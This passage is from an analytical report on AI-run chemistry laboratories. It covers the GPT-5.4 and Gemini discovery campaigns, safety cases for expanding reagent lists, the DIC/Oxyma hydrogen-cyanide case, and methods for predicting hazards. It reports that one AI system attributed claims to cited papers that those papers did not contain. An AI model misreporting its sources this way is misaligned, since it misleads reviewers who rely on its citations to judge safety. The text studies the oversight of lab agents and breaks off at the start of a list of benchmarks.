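The preprint makes the choice sound more deliberate. Rzymkowski and colleagues write that they selected TEMPO as a promising, gentler way to restore the copper. The model's notes are better evidence of how well language models reason about chemistry, although even these are a rewritten summary that OpenAI prepared for publication. Jastrzębski (2026), who led the project for Molecule.one, agrees with the notes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. He writes that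 the system was initially doubtful that TEMPO would help and that its chemical reasoning was sometimes unclear or simplistic.

The chemists chose four proposals for the laboratory. One succeeded, and according to OpenAI, experiments supported two of the other three and disproved the third, though the analysis of all three is unfinished. Three successes out of four is a good result, but these proposals had already passed a ranking program and a panel of chemists, and nobody knows how many of the thousands of others would have worked.

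### What 10,080 reactions found

Maria tested all 96 pairings of 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids, in reactions of 28.6 microlitres, roughly half a drop each. The first cycle compared ten oxidants, with every pair run under 53 sets of conditions, for 5,088 reactions. The second concentrated on TEMPO, with every pair run under 52 sets, for 4,992 reactions.

In the first cycle, TEMPO was the only oxidant that clearly helped. Two others made little difference, and the remaining seven lowered the yield substantially, mainly by destroying the boronic acid. GPT-5.4 analysed these results and proposed a second cycle that varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper and tried some related molecules. The table compares the main conditions. Copper is shown as a percentage of the sulfonamide, so 20% means one copper atom for every five sulfonamide molecules.

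| Cycle and conditions | Copper | Average yield | Reactions above 30% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no added oxidant | 10% | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| First, one TEMPO per sulfonamide | 10% | 19.6% | 26.6% |
| Second, no added oxidant | 20% | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Second, two TEMPO per sulfonamide | 20% | 25.2% | 37.5% |

Under the best conditions, average yields rose for 7 of the 8 boronic acids and 10 of the 12 sulfonamides. A cheaper relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked about as well. The plastics industry uses it in bulk, and chemists can wash it out of the product with water.

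The improvement is useful, but more than 60% of the reactions still gave less than 30% yield. The yields are estimates, because the team calculated how strongly each product should absorb light instead of calibrating with a pure sample. Rzymkowski and colleagues also chose the best-performing conditions from the same data they used to measure the improvement, which tends to exaggerate it slightly. However, yields generally rose with the amount of TEMPO, which would be unlikely if the improvement were due to luck.

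The bench-scale tests are more convincing. Human chemists first repeated four pairs that had done well with TEMPO in the small wells. They gave the version without TEMPO four times as much copper, the amount at which it had performed best. Three pairs still did better with TEMPO, with yields rising from 10% to 33%, 27% to 59% and 36% to 99%. The fourth pair's yield fell from 49% to 42%.

The chemists then tested ten more boronic acids, nine of which the robots had never used. Eight gave more product with TEMPO, one gave slightly less, and one gave about a quarter as much. In total, 11 of the 14 pairs gave more product with TEMPO, and 8 gave more than twice as much. The nine new boronic acids are the best evidence that the effect is real, because nobody had selected them for responding well to TEMPO.

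### What people corrected, and why

According to OpenAI, the largest human correction was to remove dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), a common solvent, from the experiments. Chemists feared that it would react with the stronger oxidants used for comparison. Maria dissolved the starting materials in dimethylacetamide instead.

The model's notes also raise a problem with DMSO. The laboratory's stock solutions contained so much of it that a mixture meant to test another solvent could end up nearly half DMSO, making the comparison misleading. Some of the same plans combined DMSO with peroxides without addressing whether the two might react.

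A reaction between a solvent and an oxidant can use up the oxidant and spoil the comparison, and it can also release heat or gas. OpenAI doesn't specify which of these worried the chemists. It mentions the change in its account of how people edited the experimental plans, but not in its section on precautions. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told R&D World that people made only "minor corrections to experimental procedures", which suggests that the company didn't consider this change an important safety decision.

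Rzymkowski and colleagues also chose the oxidant doses with results in mind, using the stronger ones at half the dose of the milder ones to reduce damage to the ingredients. In the model's notes, a single phrase in a list of rejected ideas gives "decomposition or handling concerns" as a reason to avoid strong peroxides. The laboratory tested several peroxides anyway.

The reagent behind the discovery was one of the mildest on the list, and the substances included for comparison made the correction necessary. A reviewer who checked only the proposal's main idea, that TEMPO might help, would have had no reason to look at DMSO. To find the problem, someone had to check every oxidant against every solvent.

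OpenAI's stated safeguards for the project mostly address deliberate misuse. The company chose an ordinary problem in drug chemistry, and the experiments involved no toxins or chemical weapons. GPT-5.4 had already gone through evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and OpenAI had designed the system to refuse harmful requests. Human chemists also selected the proposals, reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the equipment.

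These human checks could also catch accidental hazards, and the DMSO correction may be an example. But OpenAI doesn't say what the reviewers looked for, whether they had a checklist, or whether anyone other than the project's own chemists had to approve a new reagent. It presents the review as a control on misuse and experiment quality.

### The nitrogen campaign

Less information is available about the Gemini campaign. The fullest account is *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家 that draws on TechCrunch's reporting and quotes the companies' preprint. *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* (2026), published by UA.News, also summarises TechCrunch and gives the same figures. These accounts are weaker evidence than the Chan–Lam preprint because journalists chose which details to report.

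The project began on 2 October. Researchers asked Gemini and Maria to look for valuable new reagents that would enable new reactions, and to design the chemistry so that every step took place in one vessel to reduce costs. Within three days, the system had a research idea and a detailed plan. The plan was to connect two common types of building block and then remove one nitrogen atom, leaving a direct bond between two carbon atoms.

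Chemists call this kind of precise change to a molecule's framework "skeletal editing." It could be valuable because many drugs contain carbon-carbon bonds of this type, and making them often takes several operations.

On 12 October, Maria spent 30 minutes planning 384 experiments, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later. Six days later, Maria had analysed the results, which included some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen atom remained in almost every case.

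Human chemists then examined the products and found the cause. Two ingredients, present in nearly all of the 384 experiments, were reacting with each other. According to the preprint, neither the researchers nor the AI system had realised that the two ingredients were incompatible. The AI's one successful experiment didn't contain the pair.

After running some tests themselves, the chemists asked Gemini and Maria to plan another round that would replace the problem ingredient and adjust other conditions. In that round, 37 of 96 experiments succeeded. In a final round, the laboratory ran seven reactions with all the steps in one vessel, and six gave the intended result. By 1 November, the team had concluded that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

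Six out of seven is a higher success rate than 37 out of 96, but the team probably used what it had learned from the 96 reactions to choose the last seven. So the two rates can't show how much the method itself improved between rounds.

Inc. Russia (2026) adds that the researchers made 52 compounds, of which 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative, although nobody has tested it on an industrial scale. The lower cost is probably the more useful result. The make-on-demand libraries show how easily chemists can design molecules that nobody has made, so a missing catalogue entry is weak evidence of a discovery. The specialised alternative also suggests that chemists could already make this kind of change, and that the novelty is in the method.

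Both IT之家 and UA.News attribute the failed experiments to the incompatibility, and neither mentions any danger. There may have been none, since two substances can react with each other and ruin a synthesis without producing heat, gas or anything toxic.

Still, chemists also use the word "incompatible" for substances that are dangerous to mix, and finding such pairs is a central part of a hazard review. People reviewed and changed this plan before the robots started, but missed a reaction between two of its main ingredients. They may have been looking for dangerous combinations rather than unproductive ones, which reference books cover less well. One missed reaction isn't enough to judge how reliable human review is, but it shows that chemists can approve a plan without foreseeing how its ingredients will react with each other.

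The system also attributed claims to some of the papers it cited that those papers didn't contain. This matters for safety as well as discovery, because an agent that proposes an unfamiliar reagent will often cite papers to support it, and a reviewer may be tempted to trust those citations.

### Open choice or the number of experiments?

Jastrzębski thinks the Chan–Lam discovery depended on scale. He calls it "engineered serendipity" because the laboratory could run enough reactions to test a reagent that the model didn't expect to work. With fewer experiments, he argues, the model would probably have given TEMPO low priority and never found the effect. He works for a company that sells this kind of experimentation, and nobody has tested his claim by limiting the same model to fewer experiments.

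The first cycle compared TEMPO with no added oxidant in only 192 reactions, 96 of each, or about 2% of the campaign. A much smaller laboratory could have detected the effect if it had known what to test. Large capacity mattered mostly because it made it easy to include a doubtful idea. Testing many different starting materials also mattered, because TEMPO failed to help 3 of the 14 pairs at bench scale, and a chemist who tried only those would have given up on it.

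However, running thousands of reactions had apparently not been enough to reveal that TEMPO improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides. In 2025, Abigail Doyle's research group published a study of the same coupling that covered 3,904 reactions. Rzymkowski and colleagues took their starting conditions from that study and added the comparison of oxidants. They know of no earlier report of the improvement, presumably because TEMPO wasn't among the options in the earlier work.

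This is the nearest thing to a comparison between the model's choices and a list written by people, and it favours adding reagents. It isn't a controlled test, because Doyle's group wasn't trying to find a better oxidant. A proper test would compare a language model's choices with a list written by chemists on the same reaction, using the same number of wells for each. Neither company has reported one.

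The result also doesn't show that the choice had to be open-ended. TEMPO is a mild reagent, and the team bought its reagents from ordinary suppliers, according to the supporting information for *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*. A closed list of 50 common oxidants would probably have included it. However, chemists hadn't tested TEMPO broadly, even though it appears in the early papers on this reaction. The unpopular amines that Jia and colleagues tested are a similar case.

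The nitrogen campaign is better evidence for letting models choose the chemistry. People asked for something new without naming the reaction, and the model proposed a change that chemists considered worth pursuing. The three automated rounds took 487 experiments, about a twentieth of the Chan–Lam total, so discoveries of this kind probably don't always require enormous numbers of reactions.

The size of the first round helped very little, because nearly all 384 experiments contained the same mistake. The variety among them was more useful, since the one experiment that left out the incompatible pair showed that the idea could work. Chemists also had to work out what had gone wrong, so the model doesn't deserve all the credit for the campaign's success.

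For both campaigns, nearly all the evidence comes from the companies that ran them. Four outside chemists reviewed the Chan–Lam preprint and considered the result novel, but they received it from the companies rather than from a journal editor. The preprint thanks Lam and Doyle, among others, for their comments, and few people would be better placed to judge whether the result was new. Molecule.one has published its procedures and lists of conditions, so another laboratory could repeat the work. But Byrski told R&D World that the company had no plans to release the raw data from the 10,080 small-scale reactions, so outsiders can't check its full analysis. OpenAI calls independent replication the stronger test.

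The companies also choose which projects to announce, and they would be less likely to announce one that produced nothing or that stopped because a reviewer rejected a dangerous reagent. We therefore can't tell from two successes how often open choice succeeds or leads to an unsafe proposal.

They provide even less evidence about accidents. OpenAI and Molecule.one report none in the Chan–Lam campaign, and the press accounts of the nitrogen campaign mention none. But even if every campaign had a 50% chance of an accident, two in a row would pass without one a quarter of the time. The campaigns included more than 10,500 reactions with no reported accident, but these were not independent tests of safety, because reactions on the same plate share most of their ingredients. Nearly all of the 384 experiments in October contained the same two incompatible substances, so they were closer to one test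 of whether a new combination is dangerous than to 384.

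## Why does a new reagent or reaction class add hazard?

A chemist who reviews the 35 substances in the Suzuki table can approve all 24,000 of its experiments at once. Expanding the search space invalidates part of that review, and how much depends on what the laboratory adds.

### The safety case for a closed space

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a defined operation is acceptably safe. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, a 2026 proposal for scoring laboratory robots, calls for formal safety cases and documented limits wherever robots work unattended or alongside people. For a closed search space, the argument has four premises:

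1. The list of substances is finite, and nothing else can enter a vessel.
2. A competent person has reviewed every substance on the list and the ways in which they can react with one another.
3. The review covered every temperature, time and amount that the software may choose.
4. The ventilation, the waste handling and the quenching (the step that stops a reaction by destroying leftover reagents) suit everything that the reactions can produce.

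If all four premises are true, every later run stays within what the reviewer accepted, so one review covers them all. Each kind of expansion makes a different premise false.

| Expansion | What stops being true | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wider range of conditions | The review covered every setting | Whether any approved mixture becomes unstable at the new setting |
| New reagent | The review covered every substance and how they react together | The new substance, and everything it can come into contact with |
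| New reaction class | The equipment suits everything the reactions produce | Heat, gas, intermediates, products and waste, plus any new reagents the class needs |

Open-ended choice also removes the finite list that a reviewer could check in advance, so the reviewer has to assess each proposal as it arrives.

The formal model in *Safe-SDL* shows why an incomplete review is hard to notice. It turns each safety requirement into a rule and defines the safe region as the overlap of the regions that satisfy each rule, so leaving out a rule makes the safe region larger. If a chemist adds a reagent and forgets to write the rule that keeps it away from acids, the software permits the dangerous mixture and doesn't flag the missing rule.

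Changing only the conditions can also be dangerous. In 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when an explosive compound detonated. According to R&D World, he was making about 100 times the laboratory's informal limit for that compound. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the laboratory had no written policy on how much researchers could safely make. No robot was involved, but the lesson applies to autonomous laboratories, where reviewing conditions protects people only if someone writes the limits down and the software enforces them. In the Toronto campaign, a researcher could raise an approved limit by editing a database entry.

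### Counting the unreviewed combinations

A list of n reagents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Starting from a list of 50, the numbers grow as follows:

| Reagents on the list | Pairs | Triples | Added pairs | Added triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | – | – |
| 51 | 1,275 | 20,825 | 50 | 1,225 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 34,220 | 545 | 14,620 |

One new reagent forms a pair with each of the 50 existing ones and a triple with each existing pair. Adding ten reagents lengthens the list by 20%, but it increases the number of pairs by 44% and the number of triples by 75%.

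A third substance can start a reaction between two others that would not otherwise react. Hydrogen and oxygen can stay mixed at room temperature for years, but a platinum catalyst can ignite them. Reaction mixtures often contain catalysts, so a reviewer who checks only pairs of substances will miss some of these hazards.

Checking for hazards takes less work than you would expect from these counts. Instead of checking each combination, chemists sort substances into families, such as acids, strong oxidants and compounds that react with water, and look for families that shouldn't be mixed. The structure of an experiment also rules out many combinations. The 35 substances in the Suzuki table form 595 pairs, but only 462 of them can occur together in a reaction vessel, because each experiment uses one halide, one boronic acid, one catalyst and one solvent. Adding a seventh solvent creates 4,000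 new experiments but only 29 new pairs in the vessel. A competent chemist could probably check those in an hour or two.

The other 133 pairs can still mix in the waste bottle, where leftovers from many experiments collect. UC Santa Barbara's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* lists an ether can that ruptured while holding chemical waste. A review of only the planned reactions would miss these combinations.

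The number of pairs therefore shows roughly how quickly the reviewer's task grows, but it is a poor measure of danger, because most added pairs are harmless and a single bad one can cause an accident. The number matters more for an agent than for a person. A chemist who tries one unfamiliar reagent a month has time to look up every substance it will touch, whereas an agent could propose ten in an afternoon.

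### What a new reaction class changes

With a new reaction class, the reviewer's knowledge of the main reaction no longer applies, whereas adding a solvent to the Suzuki table does not change that reaction.

Heat is usually the first concern. Most useful reactions release heat, and most reactions speed up as they get warmer. If a reaction releases heat faster than the equipment can remove it, the mixture warms up, reacts faster and releases still more heat, which chemists call a thermal runaway. The quantity of material affects how easily this happens, but so does the reaction class, because some classes release far more heat than others.

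The control method in *Safe-SDL* shows how much a safeguard can depend on knowing the reaction. Let h be the margin that remains before a limit, for instance 100 °C minus the current temperature. The software permits the margin to shrink only at a rate in proportion to its size:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a constant that the designers choose. If it is 0.1 per minute, a vessel at 80 °C may warm by at most 2 °C per minute, and a vessel at 95 °C by at most 0.5 °C per minute. The software checks each of the AI's commands against this rule and, if a command breaks it, makes the smallest correction that satisfies it.

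To do this, the software needs equations for how fast the reaction produces heat and how fast the vessel loses it. Chemists can measure both for a familiar reaction class. If an agent switches to a new class and nobody replaces the equations, the software will calculate its corrections for the wrong reaction. The method also assumes that some permitted command can always keep the vessel within its limits. No such command exists if the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

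Gas is another common problem, because it takes up far more room than the liquid or solid that produced it. If a reaction releases one molecule of gas for every molecule of product, making a thousandth of a mole of product, about a third of a gram for a typical drug molecule, would release roughly 24 millilitres of gas. In a sealed vial with 5 millilitres of empty space, the pressure would rise by nearly five atmospheres. A laboratory that runs only Suzuki couplings, which don't normally give off much gas, might reasonably use sealed vials without pressure sensors.

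Some reactions also form unstable intermediates, substances that appear partway through and then react further. The ingredients and product may be safe to store even if the intermediate decomposes when it builds up or sits too long. Chemists who know the reaction class know when they mustn't pause, but a robot may stop at those points for reasons unrelated to the chemistry.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026), which describes a laboratory run by AI agents, shows how software may respond to such a stop. Its platform recovers from known device errors. After an unknown error, it restarts the campaign automatically unless the fault would recur, as with an impossible recipe. Most of these faults are temporary, such as a sensor timeout, so the policy makes sense for familiar reactions. In an unfamiliar reaction, a sensor might also fail because the mixture has overheated or boiled over, and restarting would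 then be the wrong response.

The products of a new reaction class may have untested toxicity. This is partly true of closed reaction spaces too, since a table of Suzuki couplings can produce new molecules. Chemists usually handle the uncertainty by treating every new compound as harmful, but that works only if the ventilation, gloves and enclosures suit the kind of substance involved. An enclosure designed for powders, for example, may not stop a gas.

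Procedures for ending a reaction can fail for the same reason. Chemists often quench a reaction with water, which is harmless after a Suzuki coupling. Some reagents in other classes react violently with water, as methyl isocyanate did at Bhopal.

### Two approved reagents and a poisonous gas

The safety case for a closed space depends on the review being right, and keeping the list fixed does not make the review more accurate. Chemists found a clear example in how they make peptides, the short chains of amino acids in many modern medicines.

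Peptide chemists commonly join amino acids using a reagent called DIC and an additive called Oxyma. Process-safety specialists ranked DIC among the most preferred reagents for this job, and Fernando Albericio and his colleagues introduced Oxyma in 2009 as a safer alternative to benzotriazoles, older additives that can explode. In 2019, scientists at the drug company Eli Lilly reported that the two react to release hydrogen cyanide, a very poisonous gas.

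Their tests left out the amine, which the activated amino acid normally joins, so some chemists thought the problem might be smaller in practice. Erny, Lundqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing HCN in DIC/Oxyma mediated amide bond forming reactions*, included the amine and found that hydrogen cyanide formed every time in the standard solvent. The amounts were small at laboratory scale, though they would matter in a factory. With the ingredients in equal proportions, less than 1% of the Oxyma had produced hydrogen cyanide after 20 hours.

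The amount of hydrogen cyanide roughly doubled between the end of the reaction and the end of the 20 hours. This is more worrying in an autonomous laboratory, where a robot might leave finished plates waiting overnight for an instrument. Some of the gas also seems to have escaped from the solution into the air above it. The intended reaction still works well, so a system that measures only the yield would record a success.

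The solvent had no simple effect either. The mixture that gave the least hydrogen cyanide with one set of proportions gave the most with another. A reviewer who approved the solvent based on one result could have been wrong about the other results in the table.

Chemists had used DIC and Oxyma together for years before anyone reported the gas they produce, so long use without a known accident doesn't prove that a pair is harmless. A laboratory that reviewed its peptide reagents in 2015 would very probably have approved both, and a closed list would have let a robot combine them thousands of times. In the October nitrogen campaign, people also approved two ingredients that turned out to react with each other.

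Warnings like this one can also be slow to spread. *Fast Solution-Phase and Liquid-Phase Peptide Syntheses (SolPSS and LPPS)*, from 2023, still credits the pair with an "excellent safety profile". *Uncovering the Most Kinetically Influential Reaction Pathway Driving the Generation of HCN*, also from 2023, calls HCN a potentially serious threat to anyone who runs the reaction. Other warnings never reach journals. The Analytical Scientist's *When Experiments Go Wrong* notes that companies often keep records of unintended reactions private, partly because people don't like to admit that an experiment went badly.

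A closed list still has an advantage after a hazardous pair of substances is discovered. The laboratory knows exactly which substances its robots can use, so it can find the pair and block it in one change. If an agent can order anything, it can still choose a closely related substance with the same problem after the pair is blocked.

### When the safer reagent isn't on the list

Keeping a list of reagents fixed can also keep a hazard in place. Erny and colleagues found that stopping the reaction as soon as it finishes reduces the hydrogen cyanide, and so does changing the solvent, although no solvent eliminated the gas. They also added a scavenger, a substance that converts hydrogen cyanide into something less hazardous, and it worked without slowing the main reaction. A robot confined to the original ingredients could have stopped the reaction sooner, but it couldn't have changed the solvent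 or added a scavenger.

Manne, Akintayo and colleagues (2022), in *tert-Butylethylcarbodiimide as an Efficient Substitute for Diisopropylcarbodiimide in Solid-Phase Peptide Synthesis*, found a better solution by replacing DIC with a close relative, TBEC. Its slightly different shape makes it react differently with Oxyma, so no hydrogen cyanide forms. TBEC also gave higher yields than DIC and did less damage to the amino acids' three-dimensional structure. An optimiser whose table listed only DIC could not have found this.

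The switch from benzotriazoles to Oxyma is another example. Large drug companies stopped developing industrial processes with benzotriazoles because of the explosion risk, but a laboratory's reagent list closed before 2009 would not have included Oxyma. The switch need not reduce performance. *Efficient synthesis of dipeptide analogues of α-fluorinated β-aminophosphonates* reports practically the same yield after the swap for one product (88%, compared with 86% before), though this is only one comparison.

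These examples are good evidence against a list that can never change, but weaker evidence for letting an agent choose freely. In each case, people knew about a specific hazard and looked for a substitute. An agent that tries to maximise yield has no reason to do that unless its goal includes safety. A laboratory could also have added TBEC to its list after reading one paper and reviewing one substance.

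Substitutes bring their own uncertainty. Oxyma was the safer replacement for benzotriazoles, but the report that it can produce hydrogen cyanide came ten years after its introduction. Chemists haven't gone back to benzotriazoles, and a small amount of gas that ventilation can remove is probably easier to manage than an explosive reagent. But when a laboratory replaces an old reagent with a new one, it often exchanges a known hazard for an undiscovered one. This applies whenever a laboratory expands its set of reagents or reactions for safety.

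### The accident record

Autonomous laboratories do not have a long enough safety record for anyone to check how much these arguments matter in practice, and nobody appears to have published an accident rate for them.

Published research mostly concerns accidents that could happen. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile laboratory robots, lists spills, broken glassware and contaminated gloves, and warns that a robot's usual sensors don't detect small hazards such as a vial on the floor. A robot may also drop a vial without registering it. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Chemist Eye*, point out that mobile robots carry flammable lithium batteries and might keep working during a fire unless someone shuts them down.

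Munguia-Galeano and colleagues built a system of cameras and AI models that looks for fires, injured people and missing lab coats, then moves the robots out of the way. It spotted possible hazards 88% of the time and made the right decision 95% of the time. They tested it in simulation, using recordings from their laboratory at the University of Liverpool and randomly placed hazards. This was a sensible way to avoid endangering anyone, but a simulation like this can't show how often fires or injuries occur in practice.

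Nearly all of these hazards come from robots and equipment, and would exist with any list of reagents. The faults that *La Agente Óptima* describes are also mostly device errors. This may mean that chemical accidents are rare in autonomous laboratories, or only that most of these laboratories run familiar chemistry. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and policy, finds that optimisation is the most common kind of experiment in these laboratories. Even an accident-free record would therefore come mainly from closed search spaces and provide little evidence about what happens when an agent adds a reagent.

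Records for ordinary laboratories aren't much better. Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer* argues that academic chemistry lacks the data to understand its own hazards. The Scientist's *Lab Safety in the Spotlight* describes a survey of 2,400 researchers in which about a quarter said they had suffered injuries they didn't report. APLU, an association of American public universities, has relayed a call for a central, anonymous system for reporting incidents and near misses.

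*Analysis of accidents in chemistry/chemical engineering laboratories in Korea*, by Kim, Jo and Roh, gives one of the more complete counts, with 1,380 laboratory accidents between 2015 and 2021. It includes only accidents in which someone needed more than three days of treatment, so it would leave out an explosion inside an unattended enclosure. A comparison of injuries would therefore favour autonomous laboratories, partly for the good reason that fewer people are near the experiments. It would also miss explosions and gas releases that could hurt someone the next time, when a technician is refilling the machine.

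Even a record much longer than Molecule.one's two campaigns would leave the accident rate uncertain. If autonomous laboratories completed 300 independent campaigns without an accident, that record would barely rule out a true rate of 1 accident in 100 campaigns, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 accident-free campaigns.

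*The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* asks laboratories to publish the error rate for each step, how their systems failed, and whether they recovered. If many laboratories did so, researchers could at least count failures consistently. They would also need to know which campaigns had just added a reagent or reaction class, because the many routine optimisations would otherwise hide any extra accidents in those few campaigns.

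## Can the hazards of untried chemistry be predicted?

Accident records can't yet show how much risk an expansion adds, so a laboratory has to estimate the hazards of a new reagent or reaction class before its robots use it. Chemists usually start with computer lookups that take a few minutes, then take measurements if something worries them. Machine-learned predictors and language models are newer tools.

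| Method | Input | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and reactivity databases | Names or structures of the substances | Reported accidents and known dangerous reactions | Anything that nobody has reported |
| Compatibility charts | The chemical family of each substance | Warnings about pairs of families | Differences within a family |
| Energy estimates | Molecular structure | Heat that decomposition could release | How fast it happens, and what sets it off |
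| Small-sample calorimetry | A few milligrams of real material | Heat released, and the temperature at which it starts | Toxic gas and very slow reactions |
| Machine-learned predictors | Molecular structure | A predicted property | Structures unlike the training data |
| Language model as reviewer | The written plan | A written judgement | Hazards missing from its training text |

The peptide reagents DIC and Oxyma are a good test case because they release hydrogen cyanide, which nobody reported until 2019. A laboratory checking the pair in 2015 would have needed a method that could find a hazard nobody had described.

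### Looking up known hazards

*Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards* collects published reports of fires, explosions and violent reactions, and suppliers' safety data sheets list the dangers of individual substances. Software can run similar checks. *Safe-SDL* describes ChemCrow, a language model connected to chemistry tools, which compares each request with lists of controlled chemicals, checks for explosive hazards and gets other safety information from the public database PubChem.

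A search that finds no reported hazard for two substances is hard to interpret. Chemists may have mixed them thousands of times without trouble, or never mixed them, or had an accident that a company kept private. In 2015, a search for DIC and Oxyma would very probably have turned up no mention of hydrogen cyanide, and a reviewer could easily have taken that as a sign that the mixture was safe.

Compatibility charts fill some of these gaps by grouping related substances. CAMEO Chemicals, free software from US government agencies, sorts thousands of substances into several dozen reactive groups and warns about pairs of groups that can react dangerously. A reagent with no record of its own then gets the warnings for its group.

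The charts tend to be overcautious. They flag acids with bases, for example, because the combination can be dangerous at some concentrations and quantities, although chemists neutralise one with the other every day. They also assume that members of a family behave alike. DIC produces hydrogen cyanide with Oxyma, but its safer replacement, TBEC, doesn't, even though the two belong to the same family and have the same molecular formula (C₇H₁₄N₂). A chart that gave the whole family one rating would have either ruled out TBEC or missed the gas from DIC.

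### Estimating the energy

Chemists can also estimate how much heat a substance would release if it fell apart. They compare its heat of formation, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, with that of its decomposition products. Hydrogen peroxide, for instance, decomposes into water and oxygen. Forming a mole of liquid water from its elements releases 285.8 kilojoules, and forming a mole of hydrogen peroxide releases 187.8. Oxygen is already an element, so it counts as zero. The decomposition therefore releases

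285.8 − 187.8 = 98.0 kilojoules per mole,

or about 2,900 joules per gram. Under the United Nations rules for transporting chemicals, a substance that releases less than 500 joules per gram generally doesn't need to go through the tests for explosives, so pure hydrogen peroxide deserves attention.

If nobody has measured a compound's heat of formation, a program can estimate it by adding up standard contributions from the fragments of its molecule. CHETAH, a program from the standards body ASTM, does this and looks for the decomposition products that would release the most heat. If an unusual molecule contains a fragment with no standard value, the chemist has to use the value of a similar fragment.

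The estimate also leaves out reaction speed. Hydrogen peroxide can stand on a shelf for months, but a pinch of manganese dioxide makes it foam within seconds. Because manganese dioxide is a catalyst, it speeds up the decomposition without changing the calculated energy. The hazard also depends on concentration. The 3% solution that pharmacies sell would warm by only about 20 °C if it decomposed completely.

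An energy estimate wouldn't have helped with DIC and Oxyma, because the danger came from the toxicity of the gas, not from heat.

### Measuring instead of estimating

In differential scanning calorimetry, an instrument heats a few milligrams of material in a small sealed pan, next to an empty one, and records any difference in heat flow. This shows the temperature at which the sample starts to release heat and how much it releases. The test doesn't need data on similar substances and works as well on a new mixture as on a familiar one, so it is the best reply to the claim that nobody can assess the hazards of new chemistry.

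A typical scan from room temperature to 400 °C, at 5 °C per minute, takes 75 minutes. Expanding a list of 50 reagents to 60 adds 545 pairs and 14,620 triples, as calculated in the previous section. One instrument running continuously would need about 28 days to scan the pairs and just over two years to scan the triples. At 5 milligrams per scan, the pairs would use less than 3 grams of material, so instrument time is the main constraint. In practice, chemists would skip most combinations because they have no reason to suspect them.

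Other instruments give more realistic results but take longer. An accelerating rate calorimeter keeps a few grams of material almost perfectly insulated, so the heat it produces stays in the sample, as it might in a large vessel that can't shed heat, and one run often takes a day. A reaction calorimeter measures the heat of the intended reaction as it happens and usually needs even more material.

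Calorimetry also involves some extrapolation. A scan takes little more than an hour, while a robot might hold a mixture at 80 °C overnight. A reaction too slow to detect during the scan can build up heat over many hours. Chemists have traditionally kept reactions at least 100 °C below the temperature at which the scan shows heat, but that rule has known exceptions. The standard instrument also doesn't identify gases, so it would probably have missed the hydrogen cyanide.

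Chemists also have to make a material before they can test it. They can weigh out a new reaction's starting ingredients, but an unstable intermediate may exist for only a few minutes inside the vessel. Scanning the whole reaction mixture can sometimes detect the intermediate's decomposition, but the first run still goes ahead without that measurement.

Once chemists have the heat data, software can simulate a run before the robot starts it. *Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an AI planner proposed adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, the safety software rejected the command, and the planner switched to dropwise addition over 30 minutes. The paper acknowledges that such predictions are accurate enough only for well-characterised reactions. For new ones, it recommends conservative assumptions about heat until experiments provide better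 numbers.

### Predictors and the distance from known chemistry

A machine-learned predictor estimates a property, such as a decomposition temperature, from patterns in existing measurements. It takes almost no time to run and doesn't need a sample of the chemical, but it does need data. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* (Chawla, González-Montiel and colleagues, 2026) describes chemical datasets as sparse, slow to produce and expensive to curate. Safety data are probably scarcer still, because companies often keep records of unwanted reactions private.

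Chawla and colleagues write that models with good descriptions of the molecules can reliably interpolate to new structures, meaning they can predict cases that lie among their training examples. An agent that proposes an unfamiliar reagent may need the model to extrapolate beyond those examples, which is much harder.

Chemists have a standard way to measure how far a proposal is from the training data. They convert each molecule into a list of its structural fragments, called a fingerprint, and calculate

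similarity = c / (a + b − c),

where a and b are the numbers of fragments in the two molecules and c is the number they share. If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30 / 60, or 0.5. Researchers can then sort test molecules by their similarity to the nearest training example and see how quickly the errors grow.

Nobody appears to have published such a curve for the hazards of mixing chemicals. Two results on predicting whether reactions succeed give a rough idea. Onepot AI's model for amide coupling was barely better than guessing until the company added data from its own laboratory. The SPACESHIP model became much less accurate when the team merely switched hot plates, and a few more experiments restored its accuracy.

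These results suggest that predictors can become unreliable after quite small changes, and that a modest amount of local data can restore some of their reliability. A laboratory searching for good yields can collect that data by letting some reactions fail, but it can't safely do the same with hazards, since a failure might be a fire or a gas release.

Predictions can also be wrong for chemistry close to what is already known. DIC and TBEC are closely related, but a model trained on the behaviour of one could easily be wrong about the other.

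### A language model as the reviewer

A language model can read a whole plan, including the order of steps and the waste handling, and comment on details that databases don't record. It can also combine the other methods, such as literature searches and energy calculations. A laboratory could therefore use one to review every proposal, even when another language model wrote it.

The reviewer works from text, which can cause mistakes before any reasoning starts. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model usually sees a molecule as a line of characters and has to reconstruct the rings and branches from it. General-purpose models may even split the symbol for chlorine, Cl, in two. Onepot AI's *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tested 13 models and found that their safety behaviour varied substantially with how the molecule was written, so a reviewer could give two different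 verdicts on the same substance.

Researchers have published several tests of how well these models judge laboratory hazards:

- LabSafety Bench, the best-known test, has 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules and 3,128 open-ended questions about realistic laboratory scenarios. The models have to identify hazards or predict what would happen after an unsafe action.
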